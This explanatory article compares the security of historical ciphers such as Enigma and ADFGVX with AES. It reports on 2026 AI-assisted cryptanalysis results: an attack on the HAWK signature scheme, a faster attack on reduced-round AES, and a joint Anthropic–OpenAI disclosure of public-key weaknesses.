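A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher secure. With a keyword of 19 letters, ADFGVX has 36! ways to fill the grid and 19! ways to order the columns, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸ combinations. That is far more than Enigma's 159 quintillion, and more than the 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys of AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with the shortest key. The standard protects much of today's web traffic. Painvin could read ADFGVX messages by hand because he didn't have to try the keys one by one.

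There are shortcuts to breaking Enigma too. The machine never encrypts a letter as itself, codebreakers can use a Bombe to deduce the plugboard settings from a crib, and a partly correct key gives partly correct text, which makes hill climbing possible.

The designers of modern ciphers try to remove every clue of this kind. They assume that an attacker knows exactly how the cipher works, has plenty of original text to compare with its enciphered form, and can even choose that text. These assumptions are sensible because web pages, emails and files often begin with predictable words, so an attacker today nearly always has a crib.

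AES-128 enciphers text in blocks of 16 bytes, about 16 letters, and mixes each block with the key in ten rounds. An attacker who knows one whole block of the original text can test a key by enciphering the block with it and comparing the result with the intercepted block. But if 127 of the key's 128 bits are right and one is wrong, about half the bits of the output will be wrong, just as with a key chosen at random. The attacker can tell that the key is wrong but not that it is close, so hill climbing does not work.

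Without a shortcut, the attacker has to try the keys one by one. At a billion keys a second, trying every AES-128 key would take about 10²² years, compared with about 5,000 years for Enigma's daily keys. A model that writes a better Bombe doesn't make AES easier to break, because a Bombe exploits properties of Enigma that AES does not have.

Modern systems can also fail because people choose weak passwords, programmers make mistakes, or thieves steal keys. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. Cryptographers trust it because many skilled people have looked for one since the 1990s without finding any that breaks the full cipher. It therefore matters what happens when AI models join the search, and the evidence on that comes from work other than the Enigma breaks.

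### HAWK and the shortened version of AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two results that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but doesn't hide the message. Someone who broke HAWK could forge signatures. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as one of the methods meant to withstand future quantum computers.

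HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain problems are very hard to solve. The model, working with a human researcher, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that makes the problem easier. CyberScoop reports that this cuts the effective key strength in half, so keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. Longer keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

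The practical effect depends on the version. Anthropic's code recovers a key of HAWK-256, the smallest, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan. For the versions that people might actually have used, it gives these costs:

| Version | Steps needed before | Steps needed now |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

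Breaking HAWK is still far out of reach. A million computers that each did a billion steps a second would need about ten billion years for 2¹⁰⁸ steps. The table also shows that HAWK-1024 is now harder to break than HAWK-512 was before, so doubling the key more than makes up for the loss. Still, a candidate standard that loses so much strength in one summer is hard to recommend, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack exposed no one's data. The attack doesn't affect the post-quantum methods NIST has already adopted.

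The other result concerned a shortened version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Researchers attack such versions to find out how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model made an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, the first improvement since 2013. Even a factor of 800 is equivalent to less than ten bits of a 128-bit key. PostQuantum, a website on quantum security, concludes that the full cipher withstands the attack "with room to spare", and rejects the claim that AI has broken post-quantum encryption.

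The blog Cryptography Engineering took a similar view the day after the announcement. It said that models can now understand published attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them, apparently without detailed human help. It called this very impressive but not yet "super-intelligent cryptanalysis".

### The weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming mistake would not remove them.

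The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Those standards replace public-key methods, which computers use to agree on a secret key and to sign data, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods and not in a cipher like AES. The companies have not confirmed this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they also have not disclosed whether the findings affect Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves.

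*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. He also saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if an attack is possible in principle but still expensive, or if only a few people know how to carry it out.

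These weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, which describe a theoretical method that could one day help to break encryption, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) explains. They are also unrelated to Enigma. Reading MVUEH required the key to a single message, whereas a weakness in the mathematics of a public-key method could affect everyone who uses it.

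The remedy is to switch to the new standards. American and British authorities had aimed to finish by the start of 2031. The NSA now wants national security systems to begin at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. One reason for the hurry is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to an NSA warning reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Reading MVUEH today does no harm, because it no longer matters that a German unit wanted its route of march, but medical records or diplomatic cables copied in 2026 may still be sensitive when they become readable.

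For now, Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should still allow work like Leffer's, because Enigma is no longer in use.
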